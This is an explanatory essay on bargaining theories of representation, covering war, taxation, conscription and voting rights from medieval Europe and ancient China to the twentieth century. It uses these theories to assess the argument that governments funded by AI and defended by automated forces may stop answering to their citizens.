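# Do governments listen because they need taxes and soldiers? Theories of representation and the argument about AI

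## What does it mean to say that governments listen because they need their citizens?

Bargaining theories of representation, found in political science and economic history, explain why rulers came to share power with the people they ruled. In these theories, a ruler grants subjects a voice in government, or services such as courts and schools, in return for something the ruler needs and cannot easily take by force. There are two main kinds. In fiscal-contract theories, the ruler needs tax money, and taxpayers pay in exchange for influence or services, whether or not anyone writes the deal down. In bellicist theories (from the Latin for war), war and the money and men it demands built modern states and shaped their institutions. The two kinds overlap a good deal, since early modern rulers wanted taxes largely to fight wars.

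Since 2025, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have drawn on these theories to warn that a government may not need much from its citizens if it gets its income from AI and its security from machines, and may then stop listening to them.

### Representation, responsiveness and democracy

Representation means an institution, such as a parliament or an elected government, through which some of the ruled, possibly very few, take part in decisions. Responsiveness means how closely a government's actions follow its citizens' wishes, whether or not those citizens have any formal role in government. The franchise is the right to vote, and also the set of people who hold it.

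Democracy is harder to define. The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Polyarchy*, considered its key characteristic to be the government's continuing responsiveness to the preferences of its citizens, "considered as political equals". His later book *On Democracy* (2015) lists the institutions that large modern democracies require, beginning with elected officials who control policy, free and frequent elections, and freedom of expression. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter required much less. He counted any government with competitive elections as a democracy, even without universal suffrage, as *Thoughts on Robert Dahl’s Polyarchy* (2021), a post on the politics blog Democracy Paradox, explains. A country where only property owners vote could therefore meet Schumpeter's definition while falling well short of Dahl's ideal. Many of the parliaments in the history of taxation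 represented only property owners or an even smaller group, so evidence that taxes produced parliaments is not enough to show that they produced democracy.

Representation and responsiveness can also exist without each other. In the German lands of the late Middle Ages, a prince who wanted a tax had to ask the estates, the assemblies in which nobles, clergy and towns sat. The estates had real power and used it for their own members. Peasants, who made up most of the population, generally had no seat. South Korea and Taiwan in the decades after the Second World War are examples of responsiveness without representation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes both as autocracies that had to invest in public education, and credits that investment with helping to bring about democracy two generations later. If most parents wanted schools, as seems likely, the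 two governments were responsive on this point to people who could not vote them out.

Schools don't always result from bargaining, though. A government that wants literate factory workers will build schools whether or not parents ask for them. It is investing in people because their skills are useful to it. Investment and bargaining both depend on the government's need for the population, but bargaining also requires that the population be able to refuse.

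### The bargain in four steps

All bargaining theories share a form:

1. The ruler needs something.
2. Subjects hold it.
3. They can withhold it, at some cost to themselves.
4. The ruler finds it cheaper to concede than to coerce.

If any of these conditions fails, there is no bargain. A ruler with no wars and no debts has little to ask for. A ruler who owns a silver mine has many needs, but the subjects don't have what would meet them. Serfs tied to one village have grain and labour but can hardly withhold either. And where soldiers can easily seize the grain, the ruler will use them instead of bargaining.

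A little algebra shows how the conditions fit together. Suppose the subjects hold something worth V to the ruler, and that a concession would cost the ruler P. Conceding leaves the ruler with V − P. Coercion brings in only a fraction s of what the subjects hold, because people hide things and run away, and it costs C in troops and collectors. That leaves sV − C. So the ruler does better by conceding as long as

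P < (1 − s)V + C.

The ruler can also do without what the subjects supply, so it makes no sense to concede more than V, or more than k if somebody else can supply the same thing at a cost of k. The most that subjects can extract is therefore the smallest of V, (1 − s)V + C, and k.

Suppose a prince needs 100 florins. His troops could seize 60 at a cost of 20, which would net him 40. If his subjects would pay the full 100 in return for a concession, any concession that costs him less than 60 is better than force. If he then acquires a mine that yields 100 florins and costs 10 to run, the most he would concede falls from 60 to 10, even though his subjects are as rich and as unwilling to pay as before.

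Many historians distrust this way of talking. They object that early modern Europe had too much violence, custom and inertia for its rulers to be described as weighing trade-offs, and that no single objective explains what those rulers did. This is a fair objection to the algebra as a description of how rulers thought. The four steps depend only on the weaker claim that rulers tended to take what they wanted if they could and had to ask for it otherwise.

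The main theories emphasize different steps. Bellicist writers, such as the American sociologist Charles Tilly in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, stress the ruler's need, which war makes urgent. The economists Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, who wrote on the "rentier state", focused on who holds the money, because a state that lives on oil revenue from abroad does not have to raise money from its own population. The political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien emphasize the power to withhold, which is greatest for owners who can move or hide their wealth. The political scientist Margaret Levi focuses on coercion. Forcing every taxpayer to pay is ruinously expensive, so a sensible ruler looks for ways to get people to pay fairly willingly.

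Withholding takes two forms. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two active responses to an organisation that disappoints its members. They can stay and complain, as a crowd does outside a palace, or leave, as a merchant does when he ships his capital abroad. Hirschman called these responses voice and exit. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) reworked his scheme into a formal model meant to capture what lobbying, protests, elections and conflict have in common. The model closely resembles the four-step bargain.

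### Contributions and threats

Subjects may offer a contribution, such as taxes, labour or military service, or only a promise not to revolt.

The arithmetic for a threat is nearly the same. Let V be the damage a revolt would do, s the share of that damage that repression would prevent, and C the cost of repression. The ruler prefers to concede while P stays below (1 − s)V + C. Here k drops out, because a prince who cannot get taxes from his nobles may get money from a banker or a mine, but he cannot get his own subjects' good behaviour from anyone else. New revenue therefore weakens people whose leverage comes from paying, but it does not directly weaken people whose leverage comes from being dangerous unless the ruler spends it on better police.

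The two kinds of leverage also belong to different people. Those who own or earn a lot have leverage through what they contribute. A landless labourer may have almost nothing to tax and still be able to join a riot. A ruler who faces a possible revolt has reason to admit just enough people to the bargain to end the danger, and those need not be the richest or the most productive. Soldiers have both kinds of leverage, since the ruler needs them to fight and has to worry that they might rebel.

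Most theories of taxation concern what citizens contribute. A worker replaced by a machine immediately loses the leverage that comes from contributing, but might keep the other kind for much longer.

### Schumpeter, Goldscheid and Hintze

The fiscal version of the idea took shape in Austria during the First World War, in a dispute about public debt. In 1917 the sociologist Rudolf Goldscheid argued that the war debt had brought the tax-funded state to a crisis, and that the state should acquire productive capital of its own. Schumpeter disagreed, because he thought a one-time levy on capital would bring the debt down and the state could then go on taxing as before. Neither man was chiefly concerned with parliaments, but Goldscheid's proposal would have given the state an income it didn't have to ask anyone for, which is the condition that later theorists of the rentier state worried about.

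Schumpeter explained the tax state by describing what came before it. Mises Wire's *Schumpeter Explains the Origins of the Modern Tax State* reprints the main passages in English. A medieval prince lived mostly on his own lands, his peasants' dues and rights such as tolls, mining and minting. He had no general right to tax, and a war against his enemies was his private affair, which he had to pay for himself. When his money ran out, he borrowed. When he could borrow no more, he "turned begging to the estates", admitted that he had no right to demand anything, and promised never to ask again.

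The estates bargained hard. They often had their own agents deliver the money for its intended purpose, and they resisted the prince's interference in how they raised it. At first a grant bound only those who had voted for it, so a nobleman who had ridden off before the vote did not have to pay.

On this account, matters changed when the prince pleaded that the wars against the Ottoman Turks were a "common exigency" and not his personal business. The wars certainly cost more than he could pay privately. In the second half of the sixteenth century, between about 17,000 and 27,000 soldiers manned the Habsburg fortresses on the Turkish border in Hungary, at a cost of some 1.4 million florins in peacetime, and the imperial and provincial diets granted the money. But Schumpeter thought that by accepting the war as everyone's concern, the estates made an admission that was "bound to wipe out all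 paper guarantees against tax demands". So in the founding story of the fiscal contract, the estates won control over particular payments but conceded the principle that would eventually make payment a duty.

In *The Crisis of the Tax State* (1918), Schumpeter wrote that without financial need there would have been no immediate occasion for creating the modern state. He thought princes came to need money, and raised it through taxes, because medieval ways of life were slowly dissolving into an economy of separate private households. On that view, taxes and parliaments might both be products of this economic change, and finding them together would not prove that one caused the other. Schumpeter was also writing about states much smaller than today's. According to *Making and Breaking Tax Systems* (2013), governments of the most prosperous countries in his day commonly raised around 10 per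 cent of national income in tax.

The military version is a little older. In *Military Organization and the Organization of the State*, a lecture he gave in Dresden in February 1906, the German historian Otto Hintze argued that all states began as organisations for war. Among the early Germanic peoples, the assembly of warriors was the political assembly, and nobody else had a place in it. When heavy cavalry came to dominate warfare and peasants stopped fighting, the peasants fell into serfdom. Later, as hired troops replaced feudal service, rulers wanted money from their vassals more than military service. Hintze saw this as one of the main causes of parliaments and territorial diets, or at least of their meeting more often.

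The same lecture contains the best early evidence that need alone does not decide who wins. From the seventeenth century, war on the Continent produced absolute monarchy. The Elector of Brandenburg fought his estates over the upkeep of a standing army, won, and joined his scattered lands into one state. The army was built to fight foreign enemies but also kept order at home, and Hintze judged that resistance to it inside the country had become impossible. England, protected by the sea, needed a navy more than a large army, and kept its parliament. Brandenburg's ruler needed money as badly as any medieval prince, but his standing army made coercion easier. In the algebra, a standing army raises s and lowers C.

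Hintze found Roman cases of people gaining standing when the state needed them and losing it when it did not. The republic needed masses of soldiers while it was fighting to survive, and it kept extending citizenship to get them. Under the emperors, Italians already paid no direct taxes, and after the emperor Vespasian they no longer served in the legions either, which filled up with men from the provinces. In the third century Caracalla gave citizenship to every subject, which formally ended Italy's privileged position. But this process took well over a century, and the republic in which an Italian's vote had counted for something was long gone by then, so it is hard to conclude that Italians lost their standing because they neither paid nor fought.

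Hintze found that people who carry out public duties often acquire public rights in the long run, but he denied that conscription led automatically to equal and universal suffrage. Prussia's history supports his view. It introduced universal military service during the Napoleonic wars but got a constitution only decades later. From 1849 until 1918, it elected its lower house under a three-class franchise that weighted each man's vote by the taxes he paid. Rich and poor men alike had to serve, but the well-off and educated could serve for just one year as volunteers.

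### The argument about AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens' interests largely because they depended on citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers. If AI systems come to do most of the work, they will also generate much of the tax revenue, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". Automated police and armies would also remove the people who might refuse an order, and could let a government stop unrest before it starts. Citizens could lose their influence gradually, as elections continue to take place but decide less and less.

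This argument covers threats as well as contributions, and it draws openly on earlier work. Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly's 1990 book on European states for the link between dependence and inclusive government. They cite Levi for the point that even basic functions of government rest on voluntary compliance, and Beblawi and Luciani for what happens when a state doesn't need its taxpayers' money. If AI would simply have the same effect as oil revenue on a larger scale, the warning is only as good as the older theories and the evidence behind them. That leaves the question of whether the argument about AI adds anything to those theories.

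## How did war make rulers bargain with their subjects?

In his 1985 essay on war and organized crime, Charles Tilly compared the rulers who built Europe's states to gangsters selling protection. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges for reducing it. A king who picked fights with his neighbours and taxed his subjects for their defence was often doing much the same thing. Tilly did not think these rulers had set out to serve anyone, yet they ended up conceding courts, assemblies and legal rights to their subjects. His theory tries to explain how that could happen.

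Tilly borrowed the economic historian Frederic Lane's account of how rulers profit from selling protection. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep order at home for 50 million pounds, and collects 75 million in taxes. The other 25 million is tribute, a profit he makes because his subjects can't buy protection elsewhere. Lane reasoned that a monarch would push tribute as high as possible. Officials who ran the state for themselves would also charge heavily, and would spend much of the money on their own pay. Only citizens who controlled their government would want to keep tribute low, and Tilly called such control a distant ideal. He still had to explain how people without it could limit what the government took.

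### From war to courts and assemblies

Rivalry pushed rulers into war. A lord who had beaten the other lords in his district soon faced larger rivals further away, and a ruler who put little effort into war was likely to lose his state. After about 1400, princes wanted bigger and more permanent armies, and their budgets, taxes and staffs grew enormously. Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their king to live on income from his own property and to tax only for war. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income. After a big war, taxes seldom returned to their old level.

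Rulers also borrowed. In 1522 Francis I of France, who had just lost Milan, raised 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 per cent interest. By the time Louis XIV died in 1715, war had pushed the royal debt to about 3 billion francs, or roughly eighteen years of revenue. A king in that position needed the goodwill of lenders as well as the obedience of taxpayers.

Subjects resisted these demands, and rulers had limited means of forcing them to comply. Tilly points out that no monarch could govern anything larger than a small city-state with his own armed force alone, or pay enough officials to reach every village. Monarchs had to work through landlords, magistrates and other local notables, who had some armed force of their own and might side with a revolt. So rulers crushed some opponents and won over others with tax exemptions, honorary offices or a claim on the treasury. Where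 ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. These concessions limited how later rulers could raise money and soldiers.

Popular anger was seldom enough by itself. The ordinary people in Tilly's account did best when they had allies in the ruling class, who had their own interests. Tudor England had several rebellions, but none of them changed political institutions nearly as much as the revolution that began in 1640, when a large part of the gentry turned against Charles I.

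Ten years later Tilly, in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995), drew the sequence as a diagram. Military expansion provokes popular resistance, which leads to struggle, then bargaining, and finally citizenship. He defined citizenship as a tie of mutual obligations between a state and a whole category of people. His opening case is from the spring of 1793, when revolutionary France was at war with most of its neighbours and had ordered every locality to supply a quota of soldiers. The day before the village of Seysses, near Toulouse, was due to choose its recruits, an armed crowd gathered in the street and called for people to kill the "patriots", meaning supporters of the regime. The authorities in Toulouse sent at least two hundred National Guards to search the village for weapons and arrest the ringleaders, at the villagers' expense.

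The main concession had come before this repression. The constitution of 1792 had given the vote to wage-earners without property, largely on the ground that men who risked their lives for a government should help choose it. Over the next century the French acquired rights to assemble, associate and strike, along with duties to attend school, serve in the army and pay individually assessed taxes. The chain may well describe this development as a whole, but it is hard to find in any single episode. At Seysses the resistance came after the concession, and the rioters opposed the regime that had made it.

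There is also a tension within the theory, because war made rulers more dependent on what their subjects contributed but made many of those subjects less dangerous. Rulers who were building up their armies took care to disarm everyone else. The Tudors broke up the great lords' bands of retainers, and in the 1620s Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister to Louis XIII, began a campaign to destroy the castles of rebel nobles. By the late eighteenth century most European monarchs had permanent forces far stronger than any other armed group in their territories.

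### Three paths to a state

Tilly's later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), explains why the same pressure of war produced different governments. The outcome depended on the resources available to each ruler. Capital, meaning movable wealth and credit, was concentrated in trading cities. Rulers with few cities had mostly land and peasants to draw on.

Russia and Brandenburg took what Tilly called the coercion-intensive path. Cash was scarce, so their rulers took men, grain and labour directly, which required a large state apparatus. In his 1985 essay, Tilly calls Brandenburg-Prussia the classic case of an army that was expensive relative to the country's resources. Its effort to match larger neighbours militarized much of German social life. In Russia, the tsars bargained with the nobles, giving them land and power over the peasants in return for service.

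Genoa and the Dutch Republic followed the capital-intensive path, in which governments hired ships and soldiers with merchants' money. Holland collected high taxes with a remarkably small fiscal staff because so much of its wealth passed through trade. Merchants had great influence in such places, and often they were the government. Tilly describes the result as oligarchy, the rule of a few.

England and France followed the third path, capitalized coercion, in which a large territorial state brought cities and their capital under its administration. The political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes Tilly's conclusion that the growing scale of war eventually favoured states able to field standing armies. Those states could draw on both a large rural population and capital.

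On this account, strong representation required that the people who held what the ruler needed could refuse to give it, and that they had a body through which to refuse together. Dutch and English merchants met both conditions, unlike serfs, who could not refuse. France had rich cities, expensive wars and a national assembly, the Estates General, but these did not guarantee strong representation. The assembly did not meet between 1615 and 1789, and the crown raised cash by selling or leasing charters and privileges to towns, guilds and individuals. These buyers bargained only for themselves, whereas an assembly would have bargained for many taxpayers at once, and their privileges gave them a reason to defend the system. A king who could raise enough money this way had little reason to call an assembly.

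Tilly was careful not to say that war produces democracy. In a later article on Europe since 1650, he calls democracy a rare and contingent outcome. In his 1985 essay, he warns against reading the future of poorer countries from the European past, and admits that his argument comes with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". His theory predicts only that rulers at war will make terms with whoever can obstruct their supplies, and in most of Europe for most of this period that was a small part of the population.

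### Does the history bear the theory out?

The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui, in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making* (2017), defends Tilly against many critics. One of them, Hendrik Spruyt, thinks Tilly begins the story too late. He argues that economic change came first, when the growth of medieval trade created new interests that formed different coalitions in different places. France became a territorial kingdom, while northern German towns formed the Hanseatic League and Italian towns became city-states. In his account, how well each of these could fight depended on the coalition behind it.

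If Spruyt is right, merchants might have won a voice in government with much less war, and finding wars and assemblies together would be little proof that war produced the assemblies. Schumpeter's account raised the same difficulty, because it included the slow dissolution of the medieval economy. Tilly did take trade into account. He criticized Lane for understating the importance of capital to military expansion, and he made capital half of his own scheme. He and Spruyt disagree mainly about whether war or trade came first, which may be impossible to determine because the process ran for several centuries and each encouraged the other.

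Other critics doubt that war led to effective taxation at all. Hui also argues that war weakened early modern France and Spain. Their rulers relied on military contractors, creditors, officials who had bought their posts, and tax farmers, who paid the crown for the right to collect its taxes. This is a problem for Tilly, who based his argument mainly on French history. In the same volume as Hui's chapter, Peter Haldén finds that war did not strengthen the Holy Roman Empire or the Habsburg domains. Philip Gorski and Vivek Sharma describe dynasties fighting limited wars, where Tilly described states struggling to survive.

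A contributor to Duck of Minerva goes further, arguing that early modern rulers mostly raised money by persuading reluctant partners to cooperate, for instance in leagues of cities that pooled their resources for defence. England and perhaps France were exceptions. This weakens Tilly's comparison of rulers to gangsters but hardly undermines the idea that they bargained, since they would have had even more need to make deals if they had less power to coerce than he supposed.

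Ancient China is a test case in which, by Hui's account, bankers and foreign lenders played no part. Tilly thought China fell largely outside his theory because empire was its normal condition. Hui replies that the Chinese heartland had a single government for only 991 years in all, up to 2000. During the Warring States period, from 453 to 221 BC, rival kingdoms fought with armies of peasants, and their rulers had to give people reasons to fight. Hui identifies three bargains. Peasants received land in return for military service, taxes and labour. Several states published legal codes meant to bind rulers as well as the ruled. And because courts competed for able advisers, scholars could argue fairly freely about how to govern, in debates remembered in China as the Hundred Schools of Thought.

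None of these was representation, since none produced an assembly, but they are better evidence for responsiveness. Qin, which Hui compares to a modern totalitarian state, won the wars, so the competition did not favour the kingdom that treated its subjects most gently.

After Qin's victory in 221 BC, the First Emperor sent huge armies to the northern and southern frontiers, and his need for taxes and soldiers was probably as great as ever. According to Tilly's chain, he should have had to make concessions. Instead he and his successor demanded more and more, until rebellions destroyed the dynasty in 206 BC. One plausible explanation is that peasants and scholars no longer had a rival kingdom to go to. If so, much of the apparent effect of war in the earlier period came from having several states within reach of one another.

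War put similar pressure on China's rulers two thousand years later. In 1895, as China was losing a war with Japan, members of the educated elite sent the Qing court their first petition for popular representation. The historian Philip Kuhn, whom Hui quotes, thinks they could have conceived of it only under the threat of foreign conquest. Several decades of experiments with constitutions and parliaments followed. According to Hui, the end of the civil war in 1949 stopped these experiments and left totalitarian governments on both sides of the Taiwan Strait.

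The sociologist Miguel Angel Centeno argues that Europe's total wars built strong states, while Latin America's limited wars left weak states with large debts. As McDougall (2008) summarizes the argument in *States and War in Latin America*, elites who did not face the pressure of war did not have to tax their populations or build efficient administrations, and war did not eliminate the weaker states. Centeno also thinks that weak states kept the wars limited, because governments with so little revenue could neither equip nor recruit a large army. The region is therefore poor evidence about which caused which.

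Africa has a different obstacle, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst. Land there was plentiful and people were few, so conquering territory was rarely worth the expense. Brian Taylor and Roxana Botea compare Vietnam, where long and terrible wars helped to build the state, with Afghanistan, where such wars destroyed it. They attribute the difference to Vietnam's large core ethnic group and its revolutionary ideology. Hui wonders whether the Vietnamese became such a group partly because they had fought off invaders for so long.

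Hui argues that most of these findings add conditions to Tilly's theory rather than refute it. On this view, war builds states if land is scarce, if rulers have no outside money, and so on. Each condition is reasonable, but a theory that needs many of them explains only a few places and is hard to prove wrong. This literature is also hard to use for predicting what happens to political voice, because nearly all of it is about whether war made states strong, and much less is about whether the people who paid for the wars got anything in return.

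### When the weapons come from abroad

Centeno argues that the cycle of war and taxation cannot start if a government has another way to finance itself. Tilly had made a similar point about armies at the end of his 1985 essay.

Tilly argued there that European states built their armed forces through long struggles with their own populations. The resulting agreements left rulers vulnerable to courts and assemblies, and to people who might withdraw their credit or expertise. Many of the states that became independent in the twentieth century got their armies largely ready-made from other countries, and so missed most of what Tilly called the "forging of mutual constraints between rulers and ruled". Superpowers supplied weapons and training in return for commodities or an alliance. Tilly thought this produced armies that overshadowed every other organization in their countries, and gave officers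 a strong incentive to use them to seize power.

Foreign guarantees of its borders also allowed a client state to neglect external defence, put most of its effort into controlling and taxing its own people, and survive. In earlier centuries a government that neglected war was likely to disappear, so even a harsh ruler had to keep his population productive enough and willing enough to resist an invader. *Dependent state formation and Third World militarization* also warns against applying Western models to these countries, because threats in the West tended to come from outside, from roughly equal states that had legitimacy at home. An army needs the population's support to fight foreigners, but an army that exists mainly to keep order at home is directed at the population itself.

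Tilly's argument about foreign military aid is very close to the one Kulveit and colleagues make about automated police and armies. In the algebra of bargaining, foreign military aid lowers k, the price of a substitute for what subjects provide, and cheap automated weapons would lower it too. Some forty years before Kulveit and colleagues, Tilly described the political effect they fear, and he was writing about governments that already existed.

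The comparison is imperfect. The armies Tilly had in mind still consisted of people. Their officers could turn on the government, which was his main worry, and their soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. A force of machines would remove most of the people who could do either, and whoever controlled the machines would matter much more. Client governments also escaped bargaining with their own subjects by bargaining with Washington or Moscow instead, and they had to keep those patrons satisfied. A government that depended on a few AI companies for its security might have to satisfy those companies in a similar way.

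Arms from abroad did not always have lasting effects, either. The United States armed and protected both South Korea and Taiwan through the Cold War. Generals governed South Korea and a single party governed Taiwan for decades, much as Tilly would have expected, but both countries began to turn into democracies in the late 1980s. Despite American support, both governments still had to conscript their young men and tax their factories and workers. A government that replaced both its soldiers and its workers with AI systems would depend on its people far less than either of these did.

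## Did mass armies win ordinary people a say, and what if soldiers are no longer needed?

South Korea and Taiwan conscripted most of their young men before either country became a democracy. The Polish-born sociologist Stanislav Andreski had a theory of why mass military service might matter. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), he introduced the military participation ratio, the share of a country's population that serves in its armed forces. A country of 10 million people with 100,000 soldiers has a ratio of 1 per cent. Andreski expected countries with a higher ratio to share wealth and rights more evenly, rather than leave most of them to a small group.

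Andreski reasoned that power ultimately rests on violence. A post on the blog Liberty and Power, *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), quotes his view that military organization shapes society "mainly by determining the distribution of naked power". A few thousand armoured horsemen who can win a war can also control everyone else, but rulers who need a million men with rifles to win have to arm people who may then ask for something in return. The idea goes back at least to an Athenian pamphlet of the fifth century BC, whose unknown author thought it fair for the poor to have a say because they rowed the warships.

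Andreski thought the effect of a large army also depended on how easily armed men could hold down an unarmed population. He thought that a large army under strict discipline tended to make a society more hierarchical. The peasant armies of Qin, which served a very harsh state, fit this part of his theory well.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, repeats a common account in which armoured cavalry favoured autocracy and gunpowder shifted the advantage back to mass armies. One reader objected that longbows, pikes and guns had ended cavalry's dominance by about 1500, and asked why democracy had not followed. Part of the reason may be that armies remained small until about 1850.

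### Railways, missiles and the size of armies

Before the railway, an army of millions would have starved. Wagons could not carry enough food for so many soldiers, so armies lived off the land they crossed. Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they soon ate everything nearby. Trains could supply far larger forces, and the telegraph let generals command them.

To measure the effect, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are their averages for years in which the countries were at war:

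| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew for three centuries, but the share of people serving in them hardly changed until it doubled in the twentieth.

Onorato and colleagues then compared each country's wartime forces before and after three dates. They detected no change after 1789, when the French Revolution is supposed to have created the "nation in arms". After 1859, when France first made serious military use of railways, armies were on average about 2 million men larger, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, roughly when modern cruise missiles arrived, the share fell back to about its pre-1859 level. In a more direct test, countries mobilized a larger share of their people if they had more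 railway track and a smaller share if they had cruise missiles.

The railway result is fairly convincing. Earlier research found that governments under threat mostly took control of railways and seldom built more, which makes it less likely that the causation ran the other way, with governments building track because they wanted big armies. The missile result is weaker. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and nuclear weapons had already changed what a war between them would mean. Britain also stopped conscripting in 1960, before cruise missiles were much use.

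Governments seem to have wanted millions of their own citizens as soldiers for only about a century. If serving gave ordinary men political leverage, that leverage depended on a particular stage of technology, which makes the mass army a close precedent for the worry about AI.

### Did conscripts get the vote?

Governments might give conscripts the vote in return for their service, because it seems unjust to make men risk their lives for a state in which they have no say. Or they might fear conscripts, because conscription trains and gathers large numbers of men who could turn on their rulers. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) distinguish these explanations by the timing and kind of reform each predicts. If governments are rewarding service, they should act during a war, when the sacrifice is greatest, and grant something they can give specifically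 to the men who serve. If they are acting out of fear, that fear should be greatest just after a war, when the troops come home, and should lead to broader reforms, such as an elected government.

They used records of conscription and voting rights from 1817 to about 2000. After excluding countries where all men could already vote, they had 1,371 country-years, with 47 extensions of the vote to new classes of men. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only in wartime. It had no detectable effect on women's suffrage, or on whether a country became a democracy in a fuller sense. This looks much more like governments rewarding men for their service than acting out of fear. The result rests on few cases, though, since only some of the 47 extensions can have happened during wars.

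Britain is probably the best example. When it introduced conscription in 1916, roughly two men in five had no vote. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to almost all men over 21, and to servicemen from the age of 19. The same law took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years. In 1971, while American conscripts were fighting in Vietnam, the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18.

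Other cases fit this explanation badly. Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden all widened the vote between 1915 and 1921 without having fought in the First World War, although they kept conscripts under arms. Japan introduced universal conscription in 1873 but waited until 1925 to give the vote to all men over 25. The People's Republic of China adopted conscription in 1953 and has never held competitive national elections. About a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, and most of those who went home to the Deep South couldn't vote until 1965.

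Yagil Levy, who studies the Israeli military, calls what these people lacked "convertibility", a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into rewards in civilian life, especially rights. In Levy's account, the participation ratio is only one of five factors that affect it. Black veterans had served like everyone else, but white officials in the South decided who could register to vote.

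### Equal sacrifice and taxes on the rich

Soldiers could also bargain over how the state shared out the burdens of war. In the American Civil War, men drafted by the Union could at first pay 300 dollars to stay at home. France let conscripts pay for a replacement until 1872. In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), a study of two centuries of military service policy in six democracies, the political scientist Margaret Levi examines how such arrangements disappeared. She argues that citizens are more willing to serve when they think the government makes and applies its decisions fairly and believe others are doing their share.

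Levi (1997) explains in the chapter *The Price of Citizenship* that nineteenth-century governments needed the cooperation of the men they wanted as soldiers, "whether voters or not". This was true of autocracies as well as democracies. Governments could therefore respond to people by making conscription fairer, even if those people had no representation. Where people already had the vote, they could use it to reject conscription altogether, as Australians did for overseas service in the referendums of 1916 and 1917.

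Taxes on the rich provide stronger evidence that mass armies changed policy. In an interview published by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Kenneth Scheve said that top income tax rates never exceeded 10 per cent before 1914. In the advanced economies that mobilized for the First World War, the top rate rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent, according to *Taxation as Compensation*, New Rambler Review's review of Scheve and Stasavage's book *Taxing the Rich*. During the Second World War, some countries raised it above 90 per cent.

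Wider voting rights are another possible explanation, since poorer voters might be expected to tax the rich. Scheve and Stasavage, in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, tested this on inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000. They compared tax changes in countries that extended the vote or mobilized for war with changes over the same years in countries that did not. Mobilization had a strong effect, while extending the vote had little. Juliana Londoño Vélez, in an abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), reports a similar result for income tax in wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served. In France, nearly all men had been able to vote since 1848, but the country adopted a general income tax only in 1914.

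Scheve argues that the need for money alone does not explain why governments taxed the rich in wartime, because the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most. He and Stasavage think the winning argument was that if the state conscripts poor men's labour, it should in fairness conscript rich men's money too. Democracies responded to this argument more than other governments did. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, add that the rich also had reason to resist, because they expected the war to destroy some of their wealth. In their data on up to 18 countries, mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent the increase.

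So poorer citizens did not get this concession through the vote alone. Military service also helped, when they could already vote or soon would. Scheve does not expect such high tax rates to return, partly because he thinks drones and professional soldiers will fight future wars. Top rates have fallen a long way since the mass army disappeared, but other things changed in the same decades, including how easily the rich could move their money abroad, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the end of conscription caused.

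### Rulers who bought their soldiers

Many rulers avoided depending on their own people for soldiers by hiring foreigners. Roughly half the soldiers of the Dutch Republic came from abroad. In several battles late in the Thirty Years War, foreigners made up more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command. Dutch leaders still had to bargain with the merchants whose money paid for these troops, but ordinary Dutchmen had less to bargain with because foreigners could fight in their place.

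Muslim rulers in the Middle Ages bought boys from outside the Muslim world, often from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and trained them as soldiers known as mamluks. These men had no local families or estates, and at first depended entirely on the ruler who had bought them. Western European kings of the same period raised armies through their lords, who controlled land and could refuse to come.

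Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, argue that this difference helped Europe develop limits on royal power. They found that Christian and Muslim rulers had reigns of about equal length in the eighth century, but that Christian kings later ruled for longer than Muslim sultans. They suggest that European lords could constrain a king through bargaining, which made government more stable, whereas local notables had much less to bargain with when the sultan's army came from elsewhere.

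The length of a reign is only an indirect measure of this. A king may last because he has made concessions to his lords, or because everyone agrees that his eldest son will succeed him. That custom spread in Europe over the same centuries. The comparison also concerns lords, who were a tiny part of the population. European peasants gained little when a king had to negotiate with the baron who ruled them.

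In 1250 mamluks in Egypt murdered their sultan and took power. The sultan no longer depended on his subjects, but he had come to depend on his soldiers. Blaydes describes in a separate study of Egyptian land rights how the mamluks governed the country until 1517 and controlled most of its farmland, which they distributed in temporary grants to their own members and other servants of the state. Egyptian farmers gained nothing from the change of rulers.

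### The end of conscription

Britain, the United States, France, Italy and Spain all ended conscription without taking the vote away from anyone as a result. Britain ended it in 1960, the United States in 1973, and the other three after the Cold War. Britain also lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969. If ordinary people owed their political rights to military service, they might have been expected to lose those rights when governments stopped calling them up.

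This is the best evidence against a simple version of the theory, in which people keep their rights only while the army needs their service. People can evidently keep a right after the bargain that won it has ended. Once nearly everyone can vote, a party that proposed to take the vote away from former conscripts would have to ask them for their votes.

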